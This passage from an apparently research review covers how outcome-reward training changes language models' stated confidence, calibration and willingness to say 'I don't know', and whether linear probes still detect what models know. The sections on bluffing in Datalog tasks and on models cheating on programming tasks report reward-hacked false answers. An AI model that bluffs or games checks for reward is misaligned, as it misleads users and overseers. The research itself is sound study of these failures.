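| GPQA | 39.4 / 62.6 / 63.6 | 0.411 / 0.217 / 0.174 | 0.603 / 0.798 / 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA | 31.2 / 48.1 / 50.4 | 0.446 / 0.352 / 0.298 | 0.644 / 0.659 / 0.665 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 42.7 / 73.3 / 84.7 | 0.472 / 0.152 / 0.074 | 0.556 / 0.777 / 0.876 |
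| SimpleQA | 5.3 / 7.3 / 6.8 | 0.623 / 0.702 / 0.624 | 0.615 / 0.611 / 0.615 |
| FreshQA | 35.2 / 36.3 / 36.2 | 0.438 / 0.483 / 0.442 | 0.732 / 0.769 / 0.789 |

The step from the distilled model to the one with reinforcement learning is the most relevant to outcome reward. Across both sizes, ECE fell in all 12 comparisons, while AUROC rose in nine and never fell by more than 0.016. Higher accuracy cannot explain all of the improvement. On the AIME, the larger model's accuracy dropped by 14 points, but its average confidence dropped by about 20, from 90% to 70%. The opposite happened to the models that Damani and Finlay trained.

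The result depends partly on how Zeng and colleagues asked for the models' confidence. They write that models trained with reinforcement learning had the best calibration on reasoning tests under all three methods. But when they asked the 14-billion-parameter models for a rating in a second turn, ECE was slightly higher after reinforcement learning than before it on all four reasoning tests, for example 0.244 against 0.223 on the AIME.

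On the two factual tests, SimpleQA and FreshQA, the reasoning models rarely said "I don't know". At 32 billion parameters, the instruct model left 2,492 questions unanswered, the distilled model 76 and the model with reinforcement learning 63. At 14 billion parameters, the counts were 1,136, 102 and 103. Most of the difference was therefore present before outcome-based reinforcement learning. On the questions that only the reasoning models answered, they were right 2–4% of the time but stated an average confidence of roughly 70–75%.

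Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters to their instruct counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models scored better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643), so its better confidence was not just a by-product of better answers.

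Most of these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of outcome reward, because the instruct models had gone through different post-training. One pair comes close, the same 32-billion-parameter pair that Zeng and colleagues used. Adding reinforcement learning to the distilled model raised AUROC from 0.782 to 0.795 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.842 to 0.824 on a set of mathematics questions. ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.052. In this study, outcome reward left stated confidence about as good as before.

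### Thinking it over

The reasoning itself, more than the training, seems to produce most of the improvement that Yoon and colleagues found. They gave three instruct models a few examples of slow, self-questioning reasoning and asked them to answer in the same way. On TriviaQA, one model's AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, with no change to its parameters. Another's AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.784 while its accuracy stayed at 70.9%. (They also report a large gain from switching on the thinking mode in Qwen3, but their tables give that model exactly the same figures as a different model, QwQ, so one set is probably a copying error.)

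They then edited the distilled model's reasoning to see which parts mattered. Removing its false starts and alternatives, so that it went straight to the answer, raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" also worsened ECE, to 0.109, but raised AUROC to 0.837. AUROC rose because the model then mostly stated either 95% or 65% confidence, and the answers it gave 65% were usually wrong. Making the models reason for longer did not reliably help.

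These edits may also explain an apparently contrary result. In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in five experiments and found that long, deterministic chains of reasoning improved performance but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Small models trained to imitate the reasoning of large ones acquired the same problem. Liu and colleagues point out that all the tasks involved manipulating digits. These tasks have fixed procedures, so a chain with one mistake can look as orderly as a correct one. Reasoning about a trivia question is more likely to bring up a rival answer, which gives the model a reason to lower its confidence.

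The length and style of reasoning could also help explain why outcome reward had such different effects. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model wrote only 92 tokens per question on average, which leaves little room to reconsider an answer. The distilled models had already learned to check their own work and to state a wider range of confidence before outcome reward began. Outcome reward might preserve those habits because checking also helps a model find correct answers. This remains a hypothesis, since none of these studies applied the same outcome reward to one model with short reasoning and one with long reasoning.

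Comparisons between finished models are even harder to interpret. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) ranked 20 recent models and found that GLM-5, the most accurate, came ninth at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 came second at this task despite ranking 13th in accuracy. The models differ in size, data and every stage of training.

### Hard questions and a narrow range of ratings

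The difficulty of the test explains another disagreement between studies. Yoon and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter distilled model had a much lower ECE than its instruct counterpart on TriviaQA (0.042 against 0.129), while Zeng and colleagues found that it had a higher ECE on SimpleQA (0.702 against 0.623). Both tests consist of factual questions, but SimpleQA's are harder.

Yoon and colleagues note that this model rarely gives a confidence below 55%. On TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time, it can be well calibrated without going lower. On SimpleQA it is right 7% of the time, so if it never went below 55%, its ECE would be at least 0.48. The instruct and distilled models had almost the same AUROC on SimpleQA, which suggests that their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well and differed mainly in how high they were. Zeng and colleagues also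 excluded unanswered questions from ECE, which removed far more questions for the instruct model than for the distilled one.

### Before or after the reasoning

Confidence stated before reasoning can't be judged by the same standard as confidence stated afterwards. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each question in one half of a test and a 40% chance in the other half. Before reasoning, the best it can do is state those probabilities. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be only 0.71 because it can't foresee which attempts will fail. After reasoning, it can look for errors in a particular attempt, so its AUROC could in principle reach 1.

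Training can also change this limit. If outcome reward raised accuracy on the easier questions from 80% to 100%, the best possible AUROC for confidence stated before answering would rise to 0.86, even if the model had become no better at assessing itself.

Experiments show that a model's confidence ratings are more informative after reasoning than before it. When Yoon and colleagues cut off the distilled model's reasoning before it began, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.689, compared with 0.782 after the full reasoning. Accuracy differed by only 3 points. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate its confidence both before and after reasoning. On unfamiliar tests, its confidence rose by an average of 5 points during reasoning when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite work by Barkan and others in which reasoning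 models were no better than other models at predicting whether they would succeed at a task.

A reasoning model can therefore judge a finished answer well and still have a poor feeling of knowing, which is the ability to predict from the question alone whether it will succeed. Damani and colleagues asked for confidence only after the answer, and Finlay and colleagues report a single rating for their outcome-reward models. Their results show that stated confidence became less reliable, but they don't show whether outcome reward also weakens the feeling of knowing.

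## Choosing to answer or to say "I don't know"

Outcome-based training never rewards "I don't know", so in theory a trained model should decline fewer questions. Most experiments find this drop, although its size varies greatly. The model may no longer detect that it lacks an answer, or it may detect this and answer anyway. Results that can distinguish these two causes mostly support the second, but several of the best-known results can't distinguish them.

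### Telling the two causes apart

A model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions is a poor guide by itself. Suppose a model answers 90% of answerable questions and 30% of unanswerable ones, and that after training it answers 70% of the unanswerable ones. The cause depends on what happened to the answerable ones:

| | Answers when it should | Answers when it shouldn't | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
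| Before training | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| After, readier to answer | 99% | 70% | 1.80 | −1.43 |
| After, detection lost | 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.52 |

Here d′ measures discrimination, with answering an answerable question as a hit and answering an unanswerable one as a false alarm. The criterion is

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

and a lower value means a greater readiness to answer. A study that tested only unanswerable questions would find the same drop in refusals, from 70% to 30%, whether the model had become readier to answer or had lost the ability to tell the questions apart.

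Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply these formulas to the similar decision of whether to use a tool. On one benchmark, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples. The researchers also tested whether training could move the criterion in four models. They added a fixed direction to each model's activations to make it more likely to use a tool, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. This moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Training can therefore make a model more likely to use a tool without making it worse at judging when to use one, although this experiment used imitation rather than outcome reward.

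A criterion measured this way also includes any preference for particular words. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with reworded questions, and in four of them most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "No". Outcome reward could similarly make the phrase "I don't know" rarer without changing anything else.

A model's accuracy on questions it declined before training but answers afterwards helps explain why it declines less. If it gets most of them right, it has become more capable, and nothing has eroded. If it gets most of them wrong, the earlier refusals were sensible and the new answers are guesses. But that doesn't prove that the trained model has stopped detecting its ignorance, because the untrained model's refusals determined which questions were counted. A better test is to make the trained model answer the questions it still declines, as forced-report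 tests do with people. If it does worse on those than on the rest, its refusals still carry information. A model that declines almost nothing leaves too few cases to test.

### Mathematics problems with something missing

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO with outcome reward to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Two of the models had already been instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) and two had not (Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B). The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but every training problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward.

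The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP consists of word problems, and SelfAware of factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) contains competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered, for example by deleting a necessary number. Every model refused less often after training. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. The models' average refusal rates across the three sets were already low before training, between 0 and about 20%.

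In a second set of runs, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares copies trained with and without these problems.

| Model | UMWP declined | SelfAware declined | SUM declined | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
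| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |

Shi and colleagues do not report how often the models declined answerable questions, but the GSM8K results set a limit. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered 85% of those problems correctly, so it can't have declined more than 15% of them. It declined 85% of the UMWP problems. If the two sets are otherwise comparable, its d′ is at least 2.07. The model had therefore learned to tell the two kinds of problem apart, and was not just refusing more often. The factual results set no such limit. A model that declined every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware, so a score of 99% doesn't show whether a model can tell the questions it can answer from those it can't.

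These runs can't show whether the models kept the ability to detect missing information during ordinary outcome-based training or learned it from the new problems. The speed of learning favours the first explanation, since the two instruction-tuned models often reached their final refusal rates within 50 updates. The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions when the share was 30%. The 10% share may have had little effect because this model almost never said "I don't know", which left the reward little to reinforce.

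The test is also narrower than it looks. Noticing that a problem lacks a necessary number requires reading and reasoning, while recognizing that one has forgotten a date requires some assessment of memory, so a model could lose one ability and keep the other.

### A search model that stopped declining

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, studied models that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. They compared Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with ReSearch, a version that other researchers had trained using GRPO and a reward for correctness. Both received an instruction to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve the question. The test had only 80 questions, so the published percentages can be converted to counts:

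| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 32 | 15 | 41.25% | 50.76% |
| After training | 41 | 36 | 3 | 51.25% | 53.24% |

Precision is the share of answered questions that the model got right. (The paper gives the final refusal rate as 3.65%, but 3 of 80 is 3.75%.) The researchers conclude that training weakened the model's awareness of its own boundary, citing the drop in refusals and the narrower gap between precision and accuracy. But these are not two separate pieces of evidence, because

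precision − accuracy = precision × share declined

The gap was 9.5 points when the model declined 18.75% of questions and 2 points when it declined 3.75%. The gap would have narrowed for any model that declined fewer questions, no matter how good its monitoring was.

The counts are consistent with the model having both a lower criterion for answering and greater skill. The trained model answered 12 more questions, with 8 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. If these changes all came from newly answered questions, the model got two thirds of those questions right, and its earlier refusals would have been too cautious for its new abilities. However, some of the new right answers probably came from questions it had previously answered wrongly. The paper does not report how the answers to individual questions changed, so accuracy on the newly answered ones could be much lower. The model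 may also have become worse at detecting what it doesn't know, but three remaining refusals are too few to test this.

Results on the full test sets give a better picture of the untrained model. On MuSiQue, a set of difficult questions that require combining several facts, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct got 21.5% right with an ordinary search prompt. When allowed to say "I don't know", it declined 30% of the questions but still got 21.0% of the full set right. Declining at random would have lowered its accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points, so it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar set, it declined 22% and lost 7.5 points, while random refusals would have been expected to lose 9.5. Its refusals were therefore very selective on MuSiQue but hardly selective on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Running the same comparison on ReSearch, with a prompt that made it decline more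 often, would have tested the researchers' claim directly.

One of their training runs also suggests that the criterion for answering can fall and then rise again. During the first 60 updates, a 14-billion-parameter model received almost no reward for refusing, and its refusal rate fell from 20% to 5%. The researchers then began rewarding refusals on questions where none of the model's sampled answers was right, and the rate rose above 25%. A copy trained only for correctness wrongly answered 77% of the questions that the final model declined, compared with an average error rate of about 43%. The final model's refusals were therefore well chosen, but the new reward may have taught it to choose them.

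### Separating outcome reward from other training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited evidence that training for reasoning harms abstention. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, because they lack context, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the tested model abstained.

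Recall fell from 0.66 for the original Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for a version trained to reason, and from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 for its reasoning version, s1.1. The average drop is 24 percentage points. However, both reasoning models learned by SFT from another model's reasoning, so the drop does not measure the effect of outcome reward. They may have copied a habit of always finishing with an answer.

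The Tülu 3 models allow a more direct test because their developers released a checkpoint from each training stage:

| Stage | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After SFT | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After outcome reward | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Outcome reward lowered recall by only one or two points. It also barely changed accuracy, which rose from 0.74 to 0.75 in the smaller model and stayed the same in the larger one, so heavier training might have a larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues call the drop in recall a surprising degradation, but it is less than a tenth of the difference between the reasoning models and their originals.

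They also found that most models rarely abstained when they should have answered, which makes the two causes hard to separate. If recall falls from 0.66 to 0.46 while unnecessary refusals fall from 2% to 0.5%, d′ stays the same. If unnecessary refusals instead stay at 2%, d′ falls by about half a point. A benchmark would need very many answerable questions to reliably distinguish 0.5% from 2%.

Other results suggest that reasoning models often have information about their own uncertainty that could help them decide when to abstain. A system prompt describing when to abstain led both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain on more of the questions they should not answer, without much increase in unnecessary refusals. The prompt did not change the models' parameters, so they must already have been able to recognise some of these questions. The reasoning models also expressed more uncertainty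 in their reasoning than in their final answers. That uncertainty is an imperfect guide to when a model should abstain, because when the judge also read the reasoning, it found more signs of abstention on answerable questions as well.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested such doubts by interrupting the reasoning. They gave five reasoning models 1,000 of the altered competition problems and told them they could say "I don't know". In some failures the model invented an answer, for example by assuming a handling charge that the problem never mentioned. In others it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. When the researchers stopped these longer responses partway through and asked for an answer, the model correctly abstained at some point in more than half of them. It could often explain what was missing, so the abstentions are less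 likely to have been luck.

The researchers then monitored the models' activations for signs that a problem was unanswerable, and prompted the models to abstain when those signs appeared. Refusals by the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model rose from 21% to 74%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 70% to 67%. This is strong evidence that the model had been answering despite having information it could have used to abstain. But all five models learned to reason largely by imitating bigger models, and the researchers did not test any of them before that training, so the result can't be attributed to outcome reward.

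### Changing what a refusal earns

If outcome reward mainly lowers the criterion, rewarding refusals should raise it again. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen with 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, plus rewards for format and for facts that an external source supported. Ignoring those extra rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. They then trained another copy with −1 for refusals, the same score as for an error, so guessing was better on average whenever the model had any chance of being right. The tests used 300 questions from each of two factual sets.

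| | SimpleQA: right / wrong / declined | Chinese SimpleQA: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.7% / 78.0% / 20.3% | 6.0% / 68.3% / 25.7% |
| Refusal earns 1 | 1.7% / 57.7% / 40.7% | 6.7% / 58.3% / 35.0% |
| Refusal earns −1 | 1.0% / 78.7% / 20.3% | 7.0% / 84.3% / 8.7% |

The payoff clearly changed how often the model declined. The SimpleQA results are almost no evidence of whether it could detect what it didn't know, because it could answer hardly any of those questions, and even random refusals would nearly always have been appropriate. The Chinese set is slightly more informative. The copy that lost points for refusing answered 79 more of its questions than the copy that earned points for refusing, getting one more right and 78 more wrong. If the copy that earned points had declined at random, about 8 of those 79 answers should have been right. This suggests that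 its refusals were selective, assuming the two copies were equally knowledgeable.

Refusals initially rose even when the model lost a point for each one, then fell as wrong answers increased. Ren and colleagues attribute the early rise to the penalty for errors, but that can't be the only cause, because refusals carried the same penalty. The reward for supported facts may have contributed, since a model that declines to answer may make fewer false statements in its reasoning.

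Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that rewarding refusals is not enough if the grader is lenient. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". With a perfect grader, the model should answer only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Some runs used an answer key for grading, while others used Qwen3.5 9B as a judge without a reference answer.

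At its default setting, the judge accepted 87% of Llama's right answers and 49% of its wrong ones. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right,

expected reward for answering = 0.87*p* + 0.49(1 − *p*)

This exceeds 0.5 whenever *p* is above about 3%. The threshold was about 30% for Qwen, because the judge accepted its wrong answers less often. Both figures assume that the judge is equally likely to accept wrong answers to easy and hard questions. After training, Llama declined only 1% of new questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and Qwen declined 7%. With the answer key in place of the judge, they declined 10% and 38%. Although abstaining earned half a point, the models learned to answer nearly everything because so many of their wrong answers earned a full point.

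The researchers then blocked the words "I don't know" so that the trained models had to answer every question. Models trained with the answer key scored within half a point of their original accuracy, and on the questions they had declined, they were right as often as the untrained model. Learning to abstain had therefore changed almost nothing about what they knew.

Training with the answer key also didn't teach the models to choose better which questions to answer. For comparison, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and declined the questions where its answers agreed least, at the same rate as the trained model. On average, the trained models scored 0.8 points lower than this rule on a 100-point scale. Training mostly taught them to act on uncertainty already present in the answer distribution.

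A strict judge produced a different error. When the threshold for acceptance was very high, the Qwen3.5 judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The trained Llama model then declined 98% of the new questions about such capitals whose answers it had known before training. When "I don't know" was blocked, it answered 94% of the declined questions correctly. In another experiment with a more lenient grader, changing only the verdicts on those 12 training answers raised refusals on the new questions from 5% to 90%.

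Poorly chosen refusals therefore don't prove poor monitoring either. The Llama model declined a whole category of questions, those about former states, because similar answers had gone unrewarded, but it still answered questions about the capitals of present-day countries. Its d′ for abstention would be low on a test with many questions about former states, even though it still knew the answers.

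Some runs did more lasting damage. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, grading against the answer key marked more than a third of right answers as wrong. Four of the six Qwen runs on this dataset ended with the model saying "I don't know" to everything. When made to answer, those four models were right only 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training.

### Deployed models

Commercial models show the same shifts, but the causes are harder to isolate. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), OpenAI reported results on PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures. The older reasoning model o1 was right on 47% of questions and wrong on 16%, o3 was right on 59% and wrong on 33%, and o4-mini was right on 36% and wrong on 48%. If the models declined the remaining questions, o1 declined 37% and o3 only 8%. The share of questions answered was 29 percentage points higher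 for o3 than for o1, with 12 points more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. On balance, about 41% of o3's additional answers were right, compared with 75% of o1's answers. A model with a lower criterion for answering would be expected to show this pattern, because it also answers questions it is less likely to get right. Not all later reasoning models have moved in this direction. GPT-5-mini, for example, often abstains on SimpleQA.

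*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader form of abstention, in which a model must decide whether to carry out a task. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a conflict between two records, so that the model should complete one and decline or ask about the other. A model scores only if it handles both correctly. A model that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Of 17 models from several developers, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some models objected only after acting, for instance by cancelling a flight before finding that they couldn't book the replacement.

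The researchers also scored the two sides of each pair separately and found that a model's ability to abstain was largely independent of its ability to complete tasks. Greater skill alone is therefore unlikely to make a model abstain when it should.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of outcome reward, because the models may also differ in size, data, system prompts and other training, including any rewards for declining to answer. The 17 models also ran in four software frameworks, which may have affected when they stopped to ask.

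## Whether the internal signal survives training

A model that answers every question, or always states 100% confidence, may still have information in its activations about which answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers who examined models after various kinds of training mostly found that the information they looked for was still there, even when the models' answers no longer reflected it. However, the most direct test under reinforcement learning used logic problems rather than remembered facts. There is also evidence that a model's judgment of what it knows can become outdated when training changes what it knows.

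### Frozen and refit probes

A linear probe uses a model's activations at one token in one layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers, these are 1,024 numbers. The probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*h*₁₀₂₄ − cutoff

The *h* values are the activations. Researchers choose the weights and the cutoff so that the score tends to be positive for one group of examples, such as questions the model answers correctly, and negative for another. They then test the probe on new examples. The cutoff affects the probe's accuracy but not its AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the examples.

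A frozen probe keeps the weights and cutoff that researchers chose before training. A refit probe gets new ones, based on the trained model's activations. Suppose that before training one activation averages 2 on questions the model knows and 0 on questions it doesn't, with a normal spread of 1 around each average. A probe that uses this activation with a cutoff of 1 is right 84% of the time if the two kinds of question are equally common. Training could then have several effects:

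| Effect of training | Frozen: accuracy | Frozen: AUROC | Refit: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The activation rises by 2 on every question | 58% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The difference moves to another activation | 50% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| The difference disappears | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the last row describes a loss of information. A frozen probe alone can't distinguish this loss from the information moving to another activation. The AUROC of a refit probe doesn't show the changes in the other rows.

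Researchers train refit probes on the correct labels, so the probes may learn to do the task from any clue in the activations, including clues the model never uses. Laubrock found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated human chat messages from AI ones with a d′ of 1.73, compared with a median of 1.35 for probes of the models' activations. A probe's success on such a task is weak evidence about the model, because the words of the text already contain the answer. Similarly, a probe that predicts a model's errors may only be detecting difficult topics.

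The probe itself can also cause a weak result, as Damani and colleagues' linear probe did on HotpotQA. Even a strong result doesn't show that the model uses the information. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as Kumaran and colleagues did for abstention.

### A reward that pays for bluffing

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) applied frozen and refit probes to models that reinforcement learning had taught to give false answers. The task was propositional Datalog, a simple logic language in which each problem has facts, rules and a goal. For example, the facts might be A and B, and the rules might be that A and B together imply C, C implies D, and F implies E. The goal D is derivable from these, but would not be if F, rather than C, implied D.

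The model has to answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that follows from the facts. A program checks the proof or the list. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, *r* for a valid list, 0 for an invalid list, and *b*, which was 0.6, for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. Bottman and Oblomkov included *b* to imitate tasks where a checker can confirm only one of the two answers. For example, tests can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it has none.

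On an underivable problem, the false answer "derivable" therefore earns *b* every time. They call this a bluff. An honest answer earns *r* only if the list is valid, which happens with probability *p*. Honesty pays better on average when *pr* is greater than *b*, or

*pr* / *b* > 1

This is the same rule that determines when to answer and when to abstain, except that the false answer takes the place of abstaining. The main model was Qwen2.5 3B, first fine-tuned on similar problems. Its lists were valid 77% of the time. With *r* at 0.466, an honest answer earned an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.6 for a bluff, a ratio of 0.6. Raising *r* to 0.831 increased the honest average to 0.64 and the ratio to 1.07.

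The threshold predicted most outcomes. The model almost entirely stopped answering "underivable" in every run with a ratio of 0.8 or less, and remained honest in every run at 1.07 or above. The comparison leaves out the derivable problems, where training reinforces the correct answer, "derivable". This reinforcement also makes "derivable" more common on underivable problems at first, so runs just above the threshold became less honest before they recovered.

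When the starting ratio was just below the threshold of 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough. Training with the checker raised the share of valid lists to about 87%, which could lift the ratio above 1 before honest answers disappeared. At a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs became much less honest and then recovered. To confirm that improvement caused the recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random. The average reward was the same at the start, but improving did not increase it. All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed.

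They fitted a probe to the model's activations before reinforcement learning, at the last token of the prompt, where the model has not yet begun its answer. The probe distinguished derivable from underivable problems with 99% accuracy. These are the results after training:

| Ratio at the start | Payment for honest answers | Runs | Underivable problems answered honestly | Frozen: accuracy | Frozen: AUROC | Refit: accuracy |
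|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.80 | checker | 4 | 0% | 51–64% | 0.92–0.98 | 98% |
| 0.80–0.95 | lottery | 6 | 0–1% | 52–73% | 0.96–0.99 | 98–99% |
| 0.93–0.95 | checker | 6 | 35–85% | 87–95% | 0.99–1.00 | 98% |
| 1.07–3.00 | either | 9 | 87–100% | 96–100% | 1.00 | 99–100% |

The first two rows contain the ten collapsed models. Their frozen probes still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.92. But with the old cutoff of zero, the probes misclassified 55–98% of the underivable problems as derivable. The average score on underivable problems had risen to between +2 and +13, compared with −9 to −18 in the models that stayed honest or recovered. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27 in the collapsed models, so a higher cutoff would have separated most of the problems again.

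This closely resembles the second row of the earlier example, where activations shift but the distinction remains. It also resembles a change of criterion with monitoring intact. But the activations also changed in other ways. In the model with the lowest AUROC, 0.92, the frozen probe would be right only about 84% of the time even with the best cutoff, assuming the scores follow normal curves of equal width. The refit probe reached 97.5%, so some of the information had probably moved to other directions in the activations.

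One alternative explanation is that the probe detected which answer the model was about to give. Before training, the model was honest on 99% of underivable problems, so its intended answer and the truth almost always matched. The runs that ended partway are the best evidence against this explanation. In one of them, the model answered "derivable" on 65% of underivable problems, but the frozen probe was wrong on only 13% of all problems. Even if all those errors were on underivable problems, the probe would have misclassified only about 26% of the underivable problems, so it was right about many problems on which the model bluffed.

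### How far the Datalog result extends

The result shows that a model can keep representing the truth after reinforcement learning has made its answers false, but not that it keeps its sense of what it remembers. The prompt contains everything needed to solve a Datalog problem, so the model can work out the truth each time. Whether it can recall a date correctly depends on its parameters, which training changes.

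The reward also differs from ordinary outcome reward, which gives nothing for a false answer. This one rewarded bluffing directly, which made the test harder in one respect. But it may also have made the test easier by helping to preserve the information the probe detected. A valid proof earned 1 and an unproved claim only 0.6, so on derivable problems the model still gained by working out what followed from the facts. Outcome reward on factual questions gives a model no comparable reason to track how likely its answer is to be right.

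Bottman and Oblomkov repeated the experiment with problems whose proofs were one step deeper. The probe was only 90% accurate before training, and its AUROC in the six collapsed runs was 0.90–0.95. They also describe two related results. Taufeeque and others found that after outcome reward led models to cheat on programming tasks, refit probes for the task itself still separated cheating code from honest code, but refit probes for deception in general did much worse. Fel and others found that a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when its score was part of the training signal, as long as training did not directly adjust the activations to change the score.

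A further experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov comes closer to testing self-assessment. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty for errors. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so above a penalty of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, it should do better on average by declining. With a penalty of 9.4, the trained model declined at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty of 2.9, the trained model still answered 94%, because its accuracy had risen enough during training to make answering worthwhile. They didn't probe these models, so we don't know whether the activations of the model that declined nearly everything still separated the problems it could solve from the rest.

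### When the information moves

Other work suggests that reinforcement learning can move information much further than it did in the Datalog models. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained by GRPO on GSM8K. The probe distinguished 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions of similar length almost perfectly before and after training, with an AUROC of 1.00 both times.

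But the refit probe used very different weights. Nabi compared the two sets of weights by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.445 across the layers. The weights changed little in the first layers, but the cosine fell to 0.17 around the middle of the network. The activations also changed, most in the last layer.

A cosine of 0.445 is low but far from random, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with training. Nabi found that two highly accurate ways of choosing a direction in the original model gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.85. If many directions separate the examples well, two probes can differ even when the activations are the same.

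Nabi didn't test the old probe on the trained model, which would have shown how much the change matters. The old probe might still have worked quite well. If the activations spread equally in every direction around each group's average, the accuracy of Nabi's probe would imply a d′ of about 5.6. A direction with a cosine of 0.445 would keep a d′ of 2.5, for an AUROC of about 0.96. The same change would do more harm where the separation is weaker, as it usually is between a model's right and wrong answers. In the earlier example, it would lower the frozen probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.74.

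Nabi's task has little to do with self-assessment, because the kind of question is obvious from its wording. A classifier that used only the words had an AUROC of 0.99. Still, the study suggests that a confidence probe fitted once may stop working after later training. If it does, the information may still be present in the model in another form.

### Similar patterns after supervised fine-tuning

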